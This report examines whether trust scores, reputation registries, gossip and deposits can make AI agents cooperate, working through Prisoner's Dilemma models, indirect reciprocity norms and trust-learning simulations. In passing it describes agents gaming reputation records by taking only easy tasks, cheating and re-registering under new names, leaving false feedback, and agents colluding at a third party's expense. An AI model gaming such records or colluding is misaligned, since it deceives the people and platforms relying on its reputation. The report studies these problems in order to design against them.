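# Can trust feedback between AI agents turn zero-sum competition into cooperation?

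## Trust feedback and the incentives it is meant to change

Trust feedback is a loop in which an agent's observed conduct changes how far others trust it, and that trust changes how they treat it. Shopkeepers and sellers on auction sites have long been subject to such loops. Several research groups now want to build one for AI agents. In this report, these are programs, usually built on a large language model, that buy, sell, negotiate or carry out tasks for a person or a firm. The agents would observe one another and record who behaved well, and the record would determine who gets work, help or payment. It is an open question whether this can reward cooperation where competition would otherwise reward exploitation, and whether it keeps working once agents start to optimise for the record itself.

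Suppose two manufacturers each run a purchasing agent. One firm has motors to spare, the other has batteries, and the agents agree on a swap. Both parcels leave on the same evening, so neither agent can inspect what the other sent before sending its own. Each can deliver sound parts, or it can cheat: ship rejects and keep the good stock. Say that each firm earns 1 unit if both agents cheat, and that delivering sound parts costs the sender 1 unit and gives the receiver 2. Four outcomes follow, with the first agent's payoff written first:

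| | Second agent delivers | Second agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent delivers** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model in the study of cooperation, with the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare ways of getting language models to cooperate. In the usual terms, an agent that delivers "cooperates" and an agent that cheats "defects", meaning it serves itself at the other's expense. If the second agent delivers, the first earns 3 by cheating and 2 by delivering. If the second agent cheats, the first earns 1 by cheating and 0 by delivering. Defecting therefore earns the first agent 1 more in either case. The second agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

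A social dilemma is a game in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player gains more by defecting. The six language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested all defected when they played such games only once, with no record and no later rounds.

### Zero-sum games and joint gains

A zero-sum game is one in which whatever one player gains the others lose. The parts swap isn't zero-sum, because the two firms together earn 4 if both agents deliver, 3 if one cheats and 2 if both do. In a two-player zero-sum game, any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other by the same amount, so no deal exists that both would prefer, and repeating the game doesn't create one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) leaves such games out of its catalogue of cooperation failures for this reason. Trust feedback therefore can't turn competition that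 is literally zero-sum into cooperation.

But people use "zero-sum" loosely for any contest with one winner or any rivalry over rank, and most of these allow some joint gain. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Because one user cares about the beach and the other about public transport, one assistant can give up the booking in return for a payment, and both users can be better off. Rivalry over military strength is similar. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes nations that would prefer peaceful coexistence but arm anyway because each worries about its neighbour. If both arm equally, they have spent money without gaining an advantage.

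Hammond and colleagues judge that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, the parties' aims are neither identical nor completely opposed. That seems right, but the aims can overlap only slightly, and then trust feedback can bring little benefit.

Baumann separates two reasons to defect, fear and greed. In the parts swap, fear is the worry about delivering to a cheat and getting 0, and greed is the temptation to cheat and get 3. Trust in the everyday sense, confidence that the partner will deliver, removes the fear but not the greed, because an agent that is certain of an honest partner still gets more by cheating. In some other games, such as the Stag Hunt, defecting never beats mutual cooperation, so confidence alone would be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that abuse trust must also face consequences later, and the feedback is meant to provide them.

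### The loop in four steps

The loop runs: observe, score, share, respond.

Before anyone can give feedback on an agent, somebody has to see what it did. This is easy in the parts swap, because the receiving firm opens the parcel. It is much harder when the job was open-ended research. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand tasks to one another, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish checking the final result from watching the work as it happens, including its intermediate states, resource use and methods. Watching takes more resources, but they consider it essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where how the work is done matters as much as the result.

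The observation then becomes a score. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of training environments for agents that partly compete and partly cooperate, fully specifies one such score. One agent's trust in another is a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the partner cooperates more than a baseline and falls when it cooperates less. Increases are weighted 0.10 and decreases 0.30, so it takes roughly three good turns to repair one bad turn of the same size. The designers took this ratio from research on trust between people. A second, slower number, reputation, smooths trust over time, so a short run of good turns doesn't erase a long record of bad ones.

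Someone also has to decide what counts as good conduct. The simplest rule, image scoring, marks every act of cooperation as good and every defection as bad. Under that rule, a purchasing agent that refuses to supply a known cheat lowers its own score. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts image scoring with second-order norms, which also consider the partner's standing and can treat cooperation with a defector as a fault.

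If only the agent that computed the score can see it, the loop can support only direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me. Letting strangers read the score also makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which I help you because you helped others. Indirect reciprocity matters in a large market, where the motor firm and the battery firm may never deal with each other again.

Finally, others respond, perhaps by refusing the next deal, asking for payment in advance or inspecting more closely. In the delegation paper, Tomašev and colleagues describe graduated authority. Agents with low trust face caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. They treat reputation as public history and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for the task, so a well-rated agent can still fail to get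 a high-stakes job.

Partners' responses to trust feedback change the incentives shown in the table. Cheating gains the agent 1, once. The agent then loses 1 each time a later partner responds by defecting, because it earns 1 instead of 2. Whether these losses outweigh the initial gain depends on how likely later deals are and how reliably later partners learn of the cheating.

### Four designs and what they need

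Trust between machines can rest on things other than records of conduct. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong with six bases for trust: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. An agent's history matters less when there is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, or a hard technical limit on what the agent can do. Agents are left with trust feedback in the many dealings where no such proof or limit is available.

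The most modest design keeps the score inside each agent. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, give every learning agent a trust value T between −1 and 1 and change it at each step by

ΔT = αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T)

Here s, between 0 and 1, measures how favourable the latest outcome was, d measures harm, risk or unfairness, T̄ is a smoothed long-run value of T, and α, β and γ set the weights of the three terms. When T is high and the situation looks stable, the agent mostly sticks to the cooperative behaviour it has learned. Otherwise it experiments. The design uses only an agent's own rewards and what it can observe locally, so it works without messages between agents or lasting identities. The drawback is that T can reflect an agent's surroundings in general without identifying which agent cheated, and a cheat can always move on to strangers that have had no bad experience.

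A public reputation record prevents that. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a standard for agents that use the Ethereum family of blockchains, with registries for establishing an identity, collecting feedback and supporting claims about their work. The delegation paper by Tomašev and colleagues sketches a fuller version, a tamper-proof ledger that lists for each task whether the agent finished it, what resources it used, whether it met the deadline and the constraints, and how good the client found the result. They note that agents could game this record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Their suggested remedies include replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each about a specific skill, and rating how the agent worked as well as what it delivered.

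Gossip doesn't require a central record of who did what. In ALIGN, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, every agent has one language-model module that chooses actions and another that writes messages about what it saw. When an agent acts, a witness broadcasts a verdict in one of five tones. Agents that didn't see the act read the verdict and may use it the next time they meet the actor. A message can include context that a score leaves out, such as the fact that the partner had cheated first. The arrangement collapses if the recipients all send untruthful messages, or if everyone ignores the gossip and defects anyway.

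Deposits allow cheating to be punished without waiting for a future deal. A seller might post a staked warrant, a deposit that it loses if a claim it made turns out to be false. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* similarly links claims about validation to the validator's own stake or credential. In the parts swap, cheating brings an extra 1, so a deposit of more than 1 removes the temptation if every cheat is detected. If only half are detected, the deposit has to exceed 2. A newcomer with no history can post a deposit on its first day, provided it has the money. The design still needs a reliable judge of whether the claim was false.

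Public records and gossip both attach to a name, but a software agent's name is easy to replace. Hammond and colleagues observe that a deployer can easily create an agent and easily destroy it, so they recommend unique agent identifiers as a foundation for reputation systems. Trust also depends on memory, and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) reports that most agentic systems treat each interaction as stateless, so they keep nothing on which trust could build. According to Baumann's summary of the theory, indirect reciprocity fosters cooperation only if reputations are also accurate enough and widely enough known. ERC-8004 offers weak protection against false feedback because, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), any account other than the agent's owner or operator can leave feedback without evidence that it has dealt with the agent.

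### Where the proposals come from

The theory behind trust feedback is older than the software. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980 made tit-for-tat famous, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled indirect reciprocity in 1998. Both ideas were adopted by cooperative AI, a young research field that studies how AI systems can reach mutual gains with people and with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report by Hammond and colleagues lists difficulties with commitment and trust among seven factors that can make groups of agents fail. It recommends reputation systems, with the reservation that an agent can also build a reputation for carrying out threats.

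*Virtual Agent Economies*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the most ambitious of the proposals. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact a "sandbox economy". They ask whether people designed it on purpose and how easily trouble inside it spills into the human economy. They expect that, by default, a large agent economy will arise by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They propose instead giving agents lasting digital identifiers and verifiable credentials. For example, a marketplace would issue a seller agent a signed certificate of completed transactions, which the seller would store. A buyer agent could check the signature, but would rely on the certificate only if it trusted the marketplace. Where resources go to individual people, proof that each account belongs to a unique human would guard against Sybil attacks,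 in which one party poses as many. Regulators could revoke credentials and might even outlaw deals with unregistered agents.

Much of the proposal concerns things other than reputation. In its auctions, every user would start with the same amount of a special currency, and the aim is that nobody would prefer what another user ended up with. Its "mission economies" would use market incentives to steer agents towards agreed public goals. Automated overseers would monitor the markets at machine speed, freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to people.

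The central claim about trust feedback, from Tomašev and colleagues, is that a robust reputation system would make good standing worth more to an agent than the immediate gain from selfish or deceitful behaviour. They offer this as a design goal, and it depends mostly on the right institutions being in place. They call for pilot programmes because theory alone won't settle the question.

### Agents on a platform and companies in a race

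The companies that build AI systems also compete, and the worry there is race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to cut safety because whoever slows down may lose. The payoff table can represent this competition too if "deliver" is read as "take the time to make it safe", but the feedback loop works differently at nearly every step. A platform can log each transaction between purchasing agents, while much of a company's safety work is hidden from its rivals. Agents may complete thousands of similar deals, which is enough to produce a score. A company makes a few very large decisions, and one of them might put it so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's good opinion. A platform operator can suspend an agent that cheats, but the only authorities above rival companies are governments, which have rivals of their own.

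Hammond and colleagues argue that AI systems differ from people and corporations in ways that change both the risks and the remedies. Another party can in principle read an agent's code or test it many times before dealing with it, which is impossible with a company. Good conduct between agents also does not bind their owners. Even agents that serve their users faithfully can end up in conflict if the users' interests diverge, and agents that cooperate too well may be colluding at a third party's expense.

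Game theory applies both to agents on a platform and to the companies that develop them, wherever its conditions hold. Evidence about the agents comes from simulations of simple agents, experiments with language models, simulated markets and data from working registries. Evidence about the companies comes from models of the AI race and from what developers have done, including whether they kept their safety promises when a competitor moved ahead. If two language models cooperate after reading each other's histories, that alone is no reason to expect the firms that trained them to cooperate.

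## When trust makes cooperation rational

Under trust feedback, an agent gives up something now and gets better treatment later. Game theorists usually study this exchange in the donation game, where one player, the donor, can give up an amount c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. The parts swap is two donations made at once, with c = 1 and b = 2, plus 1 unit that each firm earns whatever happens.

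### The c/b condition

Suppose the same two agents swap parts repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance δ that another round follows. This probability works like a discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff compared with this one's. Both agents follow grim trigger, which means they deliver until one of them cheats, and then both cheat forever.

An agent that cheats saves the cost c today. From the next round on it loses b − c every time, because the partner no longer delivers and the two are stuck with mutual cheating. All the later rounds together carry a weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Delivering is therefore at least as good as cheating when

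c ≤ (b − c) × δ/(1 − δ)

and this rearranges to

δ ≥ c/b.

For the parts swap, the threshold is 0.5. At δ = 0.8, an agent that always delivers can expect 10 units in total, while one that cheats in the first round gets 3 immediately and can expect 4 more over the rest of the game. At δ = 0.5, both strategies earn 4 units, and below that cheating earns more. A δ of 0.5 means the game lasts two rounds on average, so the threshold is easy to meet when help is worth twice what it costs. If help is worth only 10% more than it costs, the agents have to expect about eleven rounds.

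All this assumes that the next partner always knows about the cheating. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, dropped that assumption. In their simplest model, a player has a good image if it helped the last time it was a donor and a bad image if it refused. "Discriminators" help only players with a good image. They know the image of only a fraction q of the population and assume everyone else's is good. Cooperation can then be stable only if q > c/b. In the parts swap, an agent would have to know the record of more than half of those it meets.

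The players also have to interact for enough rounds. Nowak and Sigmund's model requires an average of more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds, with each player equally likely to be a donor or a recipient in each round. With the costs and benefits of the parts swap, that threshold is 3 rounds if every record is known, a little over 4 if q is 0.8, and 11 if q is 0.6. More rounds can make up for unknown records, but only if q is above c/b.

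### Who has to see the cheating

Before they test ALIGN, Zhu and colleagues analyse a market in which no two agents meet twice. Each donor is paired at random with a new recipient every round, and agents alternate between the two roles. They prove four propositions about subgame perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by deviating at any point in the game, even at points the strategies would never lead to.

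If everybody knows which round is the last, the only such equilibrium is for all to defect throughout, even with a perfect public record. A donor in the last round refuses because its choice can't affect how it is treated later. The donor in the round before knows that this refusal will come whatever it does, so it refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

If the game goes on indefinitely but only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, everyone still defects. The recipient will never meet that donor again, and nobody else can react to something they didn't see, so a donor who helps loses c and gains nothing.

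That second result depends on agents reacting only to public information or to a partner they will meet again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, discuss an exception from earlier work. Under a "contagion" strategy, a cheated agent starts cheating everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches whoever started it. In a fixed population where mistakes practically never happen, fear of this outcome can keep everyone honest. In a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, which makes the strategy useless. Zhu and colleagues' result is therefore a fair guide to large markets, but less so to a small closed group.

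With a perfect public record and no known end, cooperation becomes possible. The proof again uses grim trigger. A donor that helps now pays c, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after, and so on. With a discount factor γ, which does the same work as δ, the stream −c, +b, −c, +b … is worth

(γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

and refusing is worth 0. Helping is at least as good when γ ≥ c/b, the same threshold as for two agents that keep meeting each other. A shared record can thus stand in for a lasting relationship.

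The fourth proposition replaces the record with gossip. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and then broadcasts a message to everyone. If recipients report truthfully and donors refuse anyone with a reported defection, cooperation is again possible when γ ≥ c/b.

In that last proof, a recipient's report never affects its own payoff, so the recipient has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. In a real system, a small fee for reporting or a small bribe would be enough to stop it from reporting truthfully.

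The other weak point arises when a donor meets a known cheat. Under the strategy, the donor should refuse to help and the cheat should truthfully report "defect", which ruins the donor's reputation. When γ is above c/b, the donor does better by helping the cheat and keeping its own record clean, so it doesn't carry out the punishment that cooperation depends on. The proposition still holds if refusing a known cheat doesn't harm the donor's record, but that requires a richer rule than reporting only whether the donor helped.

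### Cooperation is possible, and so is universal defection

Tewolde and colleagues prove a more general result in their Theorem 1. It applies to any one-shot game that has a Nash equilibrium (no player gains by changing its own strategy alone) and another outcome that every player prefers. The players can reach the better outcome in subgame perfect equilibrium if the continuation probability is high enough and they either repeat the game with each other or change partners and can consult reputations. The theorem also covers mediators (third parties to which players can hand their decision) and contracts (enforceable payments that depend on what each player does), neither of which requires future rounds.

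The condition in the proof generalizes the c/b calculation. The most a player could gain by departing once must not exceed the discounted sum of its later losses. In the parts swap, the gain is 1 and the loss is 1 per round, so the threshold is again 0.5.

The theorem has an important caveat, which Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. Unconditional defection by everyone is still a subgame perfect equilibrium under each of these mechanisms. If all the others will cheat whatever the record contains, an agent that delivers loses 1 and gets nothing in return. Trust feedback therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, and every agent on a platform could have a terrible score even if the registry worked flawlessly.

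What decides between the two? Nowak and Sigmund offer a partial answer using replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Discriminators beat defectors only once they exceed a certain share of the population. If everyone's image is known and w is the chance of another round, the share is

c(2 − w)/(bw).

Most of their simulations set b to 1 and c to 0.1. With those values and w = 0.8, discriminators can take over once they make up 15% of the population. With c = 1 and b = 2, as in the parts swap, they need 75%. Favours can therefore spread from a small group of discriminators if they take little from the giver, but more demanding favours need an established majority.

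Starting scores can matter too. Nowak and Sigmund also considered a population in which every player helps anyone whose score is at least 0. If more than about 74% of players start with scores below 0, cooperation dies out, even though no player's strategy is to always defect.

### Refusing a cheat without looking like one

Some agents have to punish cheats. An agent that always delivers, even to known cheats, benefits from a market with little cheating but leaves the punishing to others. Game theorists call it a second-order free rider. (A first-order free rider is a cheat.) In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, second-order free riders eventually brought cooperation down.

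In the simulation, each of 100 players had an image score that rose by 1 whenever the player helped and fell by 1 whenever it refused. Each player helped anyone whose score was at least its own threshold, k. Each generation had 125 random pairings, an average of 2.5 per player, and players then left offspring in proportion to what they had earned. After 166 generations, the only strategy left was k = 0, the most selective of the cooperative strategies.

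Under simple scoring, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles when Nowak and Sigmund let a small share of offspring adopt a random new strategy. Discriminators first drove out the cheats. Without cheats, unconditional helpers earned as much as discriminators, so the number of unconditional helpers drifted up by chance. Once discriminators became too rare, cheats could return, and only a new wave of discriminators got rid of them. Cooperation lasted much longer when the researchers left unconditional helpers out of the simulation.

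Oddly, their equations imply that cooperation is more stable when cheats try to invade more often. This is probably because unconditional helpers become less common whenever there are cheats to exploit them, which keeps the share of discriminators high.

Image scoring makes the policing problem worse, because it counts against the agents that refuse cheats. Two second-order norms avoid this. Under Standing, which Tewolde and colleagues use in their proof for reputation, an agent goes from good to bad only if it fails to do its part towards partners who are all in good standing. Stern Judging is stricter and also marks down help for a bad agent. For a donor in good standing, the three rules give these verdicts:

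| What the donor did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms of this kind in 2004 and 2006. They found eight that can keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight". These include Stern Judging but not image scoring. Under all eight, a good donor that refuses to help a bad recipient stays good.

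Richer norms require more detailed records, because an observer can judge whether a refusal was justified only by knowing the standing of the agent refused. That standing depends on how the agent treated its own earlier partners, which must be judged by their standing in turn. The proof by Tewolde and colleagues therefore requires an unlimited history of partners, partners' partners and so on. If agents see only their direct partner's past actions, the researchers can guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, in which an agent that threatens punishment might be better off not carrying it out. In their version of Standing, an agent that becomes bad also stays bad permanently.

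Agents that also take their own score into account start to limit how often they help. Nowak and Sigmund tried strategies in which players help only while their own score is below some ceiling. When every score was public, players using the most common strategy stopped helping as soon as their score reached 1, because further points would have brought no benefit. When only some players saw each act, the ceiling rose to 4. In both cases, players helped in a little over half of all encounters. This is a mild form of optimising for the record, and it is fairly benign because players in this model can earn points only by helping somebody.

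### When opinions differ

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares one opinion of each agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as a central authority assigning a reputation and the whole population adopting it. ERC-8004-style registries might come close to that if every agent computed its scores from the same entries by the same formula, but not if agents kept private scores.

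Under Stern Judging, a single mistake can spread disagreement even when no agent tries to cheat. Suppose agent A mistakenly marks agent B as a cheat and refuses B's next order. Agent C, which rates B as good, sees A refuse an honest partner and marks A as bad. Agent D has made the same mistake about B as A did, so it marks A as good. C and D now disagree about A as well as B, and they will disagree about the next agent that deals with A.

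The best norm for cooperation can therefore depend on whether reputations are public or private. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) notes that Stern Judging often ranks as the best of the leading eight norms in models with public reputations, but is highly inefficient in most models with private opinions. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) still treated the stability of cooperation under private, noisy opinions as an open question, and tested each of the eight norms against invasion by unconditional cooperators and by defectors.

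When information is private, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In another of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about 10 randomly chosen players saw each act and everyone else learned nothing. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over the long run in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50, and 18% in groups of 100, with the same number of encounters per player in all three. To sustain cooperation, a market of thousands of agents would need far more witnesses per deal, or some way of passing on what the witnesses saw.

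Sharing opinions helps agents cooperate. In the model of *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, the more players share their opinions with one another, the closer the population comes to having a single public reputation for each player. Besides deterring cheats, gossip and registries therefore keep honest agents from falling out over misunderstandings.

Sorting agents into just two classes may also be part of the problem. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputation and help take any value on a scale. Incomplete information then mainly slows the population's return to a steady state, and the model has no counterpart to the rule that q must exceed c/b. The analysis covers only small disturbances to a population that already cooperates, so it suggests that cooperation can recover from errors but doesn't show how it starts.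 Cautious scores can also make cooperation harder to sustain, because the benefit of help must be larger relative to its cost when reputations barely change with conduct or agents barely respond to reputations.

### What a new name costs everyone else

The cases so far assume that a cheat keeps its name. Friedman and Resnick worked out what happens when it can take a new one for free. In their model, a fraction α of the players leaves after each round and an equal number of newcomers arrives. Players meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each payoff is 1 unit lower than in the parts swap, so full cooperation is worth 1 per player per round and universal defection is worth 0. Anyone can look up the entire history of any name.

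When players have permanent names, a gentle rule of helping everyone except those who broke it in the previous round is enough, as long as α is at most one half. A player remains for the next round with probability 1 − α, so this is the same c/b condition as before.

If players can change names freely, one can cheat, register again and be treated as well as any newcomer. In theory, full cooperation is still possible in an equilibrium where everyone cooperates until anyone in the population defects, and then everyone defects for good. Changing names doesn't help a cheater here, because the punishment doesn't depend on identifying who defected. But a single mistyped key or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole population.

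Friedman and Resnick therefore allowed for occasional mistakes and asked how much cooperation a large population could sustain. As mistakes become rare, the highest possible value approaches 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. That is about 0.95 if a tenth leave and 0.86 if a quarter do. Players can reach this value by treating newcomers worse than established players. A newcomer cooperates when it meets an established player, who sometimes cheats it (about 58% of the time when α is 0.1). A player who cheats and then starts over as a newcomer therefore loses as much as it gained by cheating.

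No equilibrium does noticeably better than this. An old name has to be worth more than a new one to discourage name changes. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to shift value from newcomers to veterans, because value is lost when two newcomers treat each other badly. Honest newcomers bear the burden of this arrangement.

When turnover is low, each player loses only about half a unit over its whole lifetime, which is minor for long-lived trading agents. But owners who start a new agent for each job raise the turnover rate α, and each new agent incurs the loss again. The proofs also require α to be below 0.3, so they don't cover markets with faster turnover.

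An entry fee is a more open way to deter players from cheating and re-registering, and it lets newcomers expect fair treatment from the start. But players differ in wealth, so a fee large enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out altogether.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given marketplace. An intermediary checks the person's identity but uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign the identifier without seeing it, so it can't link the identifier to the person. Throwaway names are still allowed, but nobody wants one because others refuse to cooperate with them. Full cooperation is then possible again, apart from mistakes. Because one owner can run any number of software agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, and someone would still have to verify each owner's identity.

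### How much rivalry is too much

In all these models, a player cares only about its own payoff. Competitors often also care about how their payoff compares with a rival's. A firm chasing market share, for example, may count a rival's gain as at least partly its own loss. We can't tell from these models how strong that concern can be before trust feedback stops producing cooperation.

The following calculation doesn't come from the works cited. Suppose each player in the parts swap values an outcome at its own payoff minus λ times its rival's, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Each player cares only about its own payoff at λ = 0 and only about the difference between the two payoffs at λ = 1. Mutual delivery is then worth 2 − 2λ to each player, and mutual cheating is worth 1 − λ. A player that cheats while its rival delivers still gets 3, because the rival's payoff is 0. A player that delivers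 while its rival cheats gets −3λ.

Cheating a partner that delivers now gains 3 − (2 − 2λ), or 1 + 2λ. Under permanent punishment it costs (2 − 2λ) − (1 − λ), or 1 − λ, in each later round. Rivalry works against cooperation from both sides, because the temptation grows while the penalty shrinks. Delivering is at least as good as cheating when

1 + 2λ ≤ (1 − λ) × δ/(1 − δ)

and solving for δ gives

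δ ≥ (1 + 2λ)/(2 + λ).

| λ | Value of mutual delivery | Value of mutual cheating | Lowest δ that supports cooperation | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No finite number |

The result doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. In a general donation game, the threshold becomes (c + λb)/(b + λc). A donor that counts its rival's gain as a loss adds λb to the cost of helping. As a recipient, it counts the donor's cost as a gain, which adds λc to the benefit. At λ = 1, the threshold is 1 for any c and b.

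A more sophisticated trust system can't lower the threshold, because permanent cheating is already the harshest punishment available in this game. An agent can do nothing worse to a partner than cheat it, and the partner can always get at least the payoff from mutual cheating by cheating back. Forgiving rules, missed observations and changes of name all raise the required δ.

Cooperation can still be rational under moderate rivalry. At λ = 0.5 the agents need to expect five rounds instead of two, a condition that purchasing agents trading every week could easily meet. The requirement becomes hard to meet only near the top of the scale, where rivals for a single prize would be, as in some accounts of an AI race.

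At λ = 1 the game is zero-sum. The two valuations always add up to nothing, mutual delivery is worth no more than mutual cheating, and so losing a partner's trust costs an agent nothing. Theorem 1 doesn't apply either, since no outcome is better for both players. (With three or more players, two of them can still gain by working together against a third, but that is collusion.)

So trust feedback can help agents secure joint gains that already exist, but if there are none, the payoffs must change. One way to change them is to have each agent put down a deposit that goes to an outsider if it cheats. If every cheat is caught, any deposit above 1 + 2λ makes delivering the better choice even in a single round. In the zero-sum case, that means a deposit above 3. But two pure rivals would have no reason to agree to this, since each values mutual delivery and mutual cheating equally. A platform,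 a regulator or the customers waiting for the motors would have to require it.

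## Simulations of simple agents that keep a trust score

Game theory identifies strategies that sustain cooperation once agents have adopted them, but it doesn't show whether agents that learn by trial and error would arrive at such strategies. Simulations can test this, usually with small programs that play one simple game and learn only from their past rewards in it.

### How Emergent Trust Learning works

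In Emergent Trust Learning, a design by Chen and colleagues, each agent keeps a private trust value. The agent learns in the usual way, by trying actions and repeating those that brought rewards, and an add-on adjusts how much it experiments. At every step, the rule ΔT = αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T) raises trust after a good outcome (s), lowers it after a bad one (d) and pulls it towards its long-run value T̄, which limits the effect of a single unusual result. The program then keeps T between −1 and 1.

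What counts as good or bad depends on the game. Chen and colleagues developed an earlier version for Qianpu Chen's 2025 master's thesis. In that version, agents shared a supply of food, s was the fraction left when the food reached the agent, and d was how far the agent's hunger exceeded a set level.

The example below uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the settings that worked best in the thesis. The other numbers are invented: γ is 0.1, T starts at 0.4, and T̄ stays at 0.4.

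| Step | s | d | Pull towards T̄ | Change in T | New T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +0.080 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.008 | +0.072 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.015 | −0.205 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.005 | +0.085 | 0.432 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.003 | +0.077 | 0.509 |

The one bad step lowers the trust score T by more than the two good steps before it raised it, and takes T below 0.5, where the agent's behaviour changes. When T is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, the agent takes its learned action with probability 1 − ε, where ε is its exploration rate. Otherwise that probability is ε, so an agent with a low ε mostly tries something else.

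The exploration rate depends on how much trust has been fluctuating. It grows by 10% per step, up to 0.9, while trust is unsettled, and shrinks by 0.5% per step while trust is steady. The rate can therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in 24 unsettled steps, but takes about 440 steady steps to fall back to 0.1.

### A grid, a tower and a tournament

In the first of three tests, agents moved around a grid and harvested resources from its tiles. After a harvest, a tile yielded little or nothing for a while. Over 30 runs, agents with the trust module clashed less often, exhausted fewer tiles and left more resources on the map than the same learners without it. Chen and colleagues plot these three results but not the agents' earnings, which they describe only as competitive. The omission matters because agents that leave more for others may simply be earning less.

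The second test used a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform with 4 units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent can eat 0, 1 or 2 units as it passes. Each unit eaten earns 1 point, and an agent that reaches maximum hunger dies and loses 1 point. The program shuffles the agents between floors after every round.

The Tower is close to a zero-sum game. The agents eat 4 units in total whether they take 1 each or the top two take 2 each, so one agent's extra food is always another's loss. The agents can gain jointly only by avoiding starvation.

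Chen and colleagues compared their agents with two textbook methods, Q-learning and Monte Carlo control, which keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Neither method achieved stable cooperation, while the trust agents stayed above 90% on the success measure. In another run, the researchers forced every agent to eat 2 units for the first 200 episodes. Success was near zero during that phase and passed 90% after about 3,000 episodes. In Chen's thesis, longer periods of forced greed delayed recovery but didn't prevent it. After 2,000 episodes of forced greed, the agents had still caught up by about episode 4,000.

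It is less clear that the agents learned to cooperate. According to the pseudocode in the thesis, an agent is programmed to eat exactly 1 unit when its trust is above 0.5 and its hunger is not too high. Chen noticed that the success curve was almost flat from the beginning. The fixed rule explains this more simply than Chen's suggestion that the agents might have settled on a good strategy very quickly. The 2026 paper describes the action rule in more general terms but reports much the same Tower results, so it may well use the same rule.

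The 2026 paper presents the result as near-perfect survival, but the thesis defines success as the share of agents that take at most 1 unit, so an agent that eats nothing counts as a success even if it is starving. Agents can also go short when the success rate is high. If each agent independently takes 2 units a tenth of the time, the success rate will average 90%, but in about 27% of rounds at least one agent above the bottom floor will take 2 units, and someone further down will miss out unless another agent skips its meal.

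Trust in the Tower depends on luck as well as conduct. If everyone takes exactly 1 unit, s is 0.75 on the second floor from the top but only 0.25 at the bottom. This probably helps explain why trust recovered more slowly on the lower floors after the forced greed. Success also depended on the settings, and was about 75% in the thesis with α at 0.01 instead of 0.1.

The third test was a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with 500 rounds per match. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0. The opponents included tit-for-tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect, a random player and two players that changed their behaviour partway through. Chen and colleagues counted a match as a success if a player averaged more than 2.5 points per round, and their trust agent had the highest success rate.

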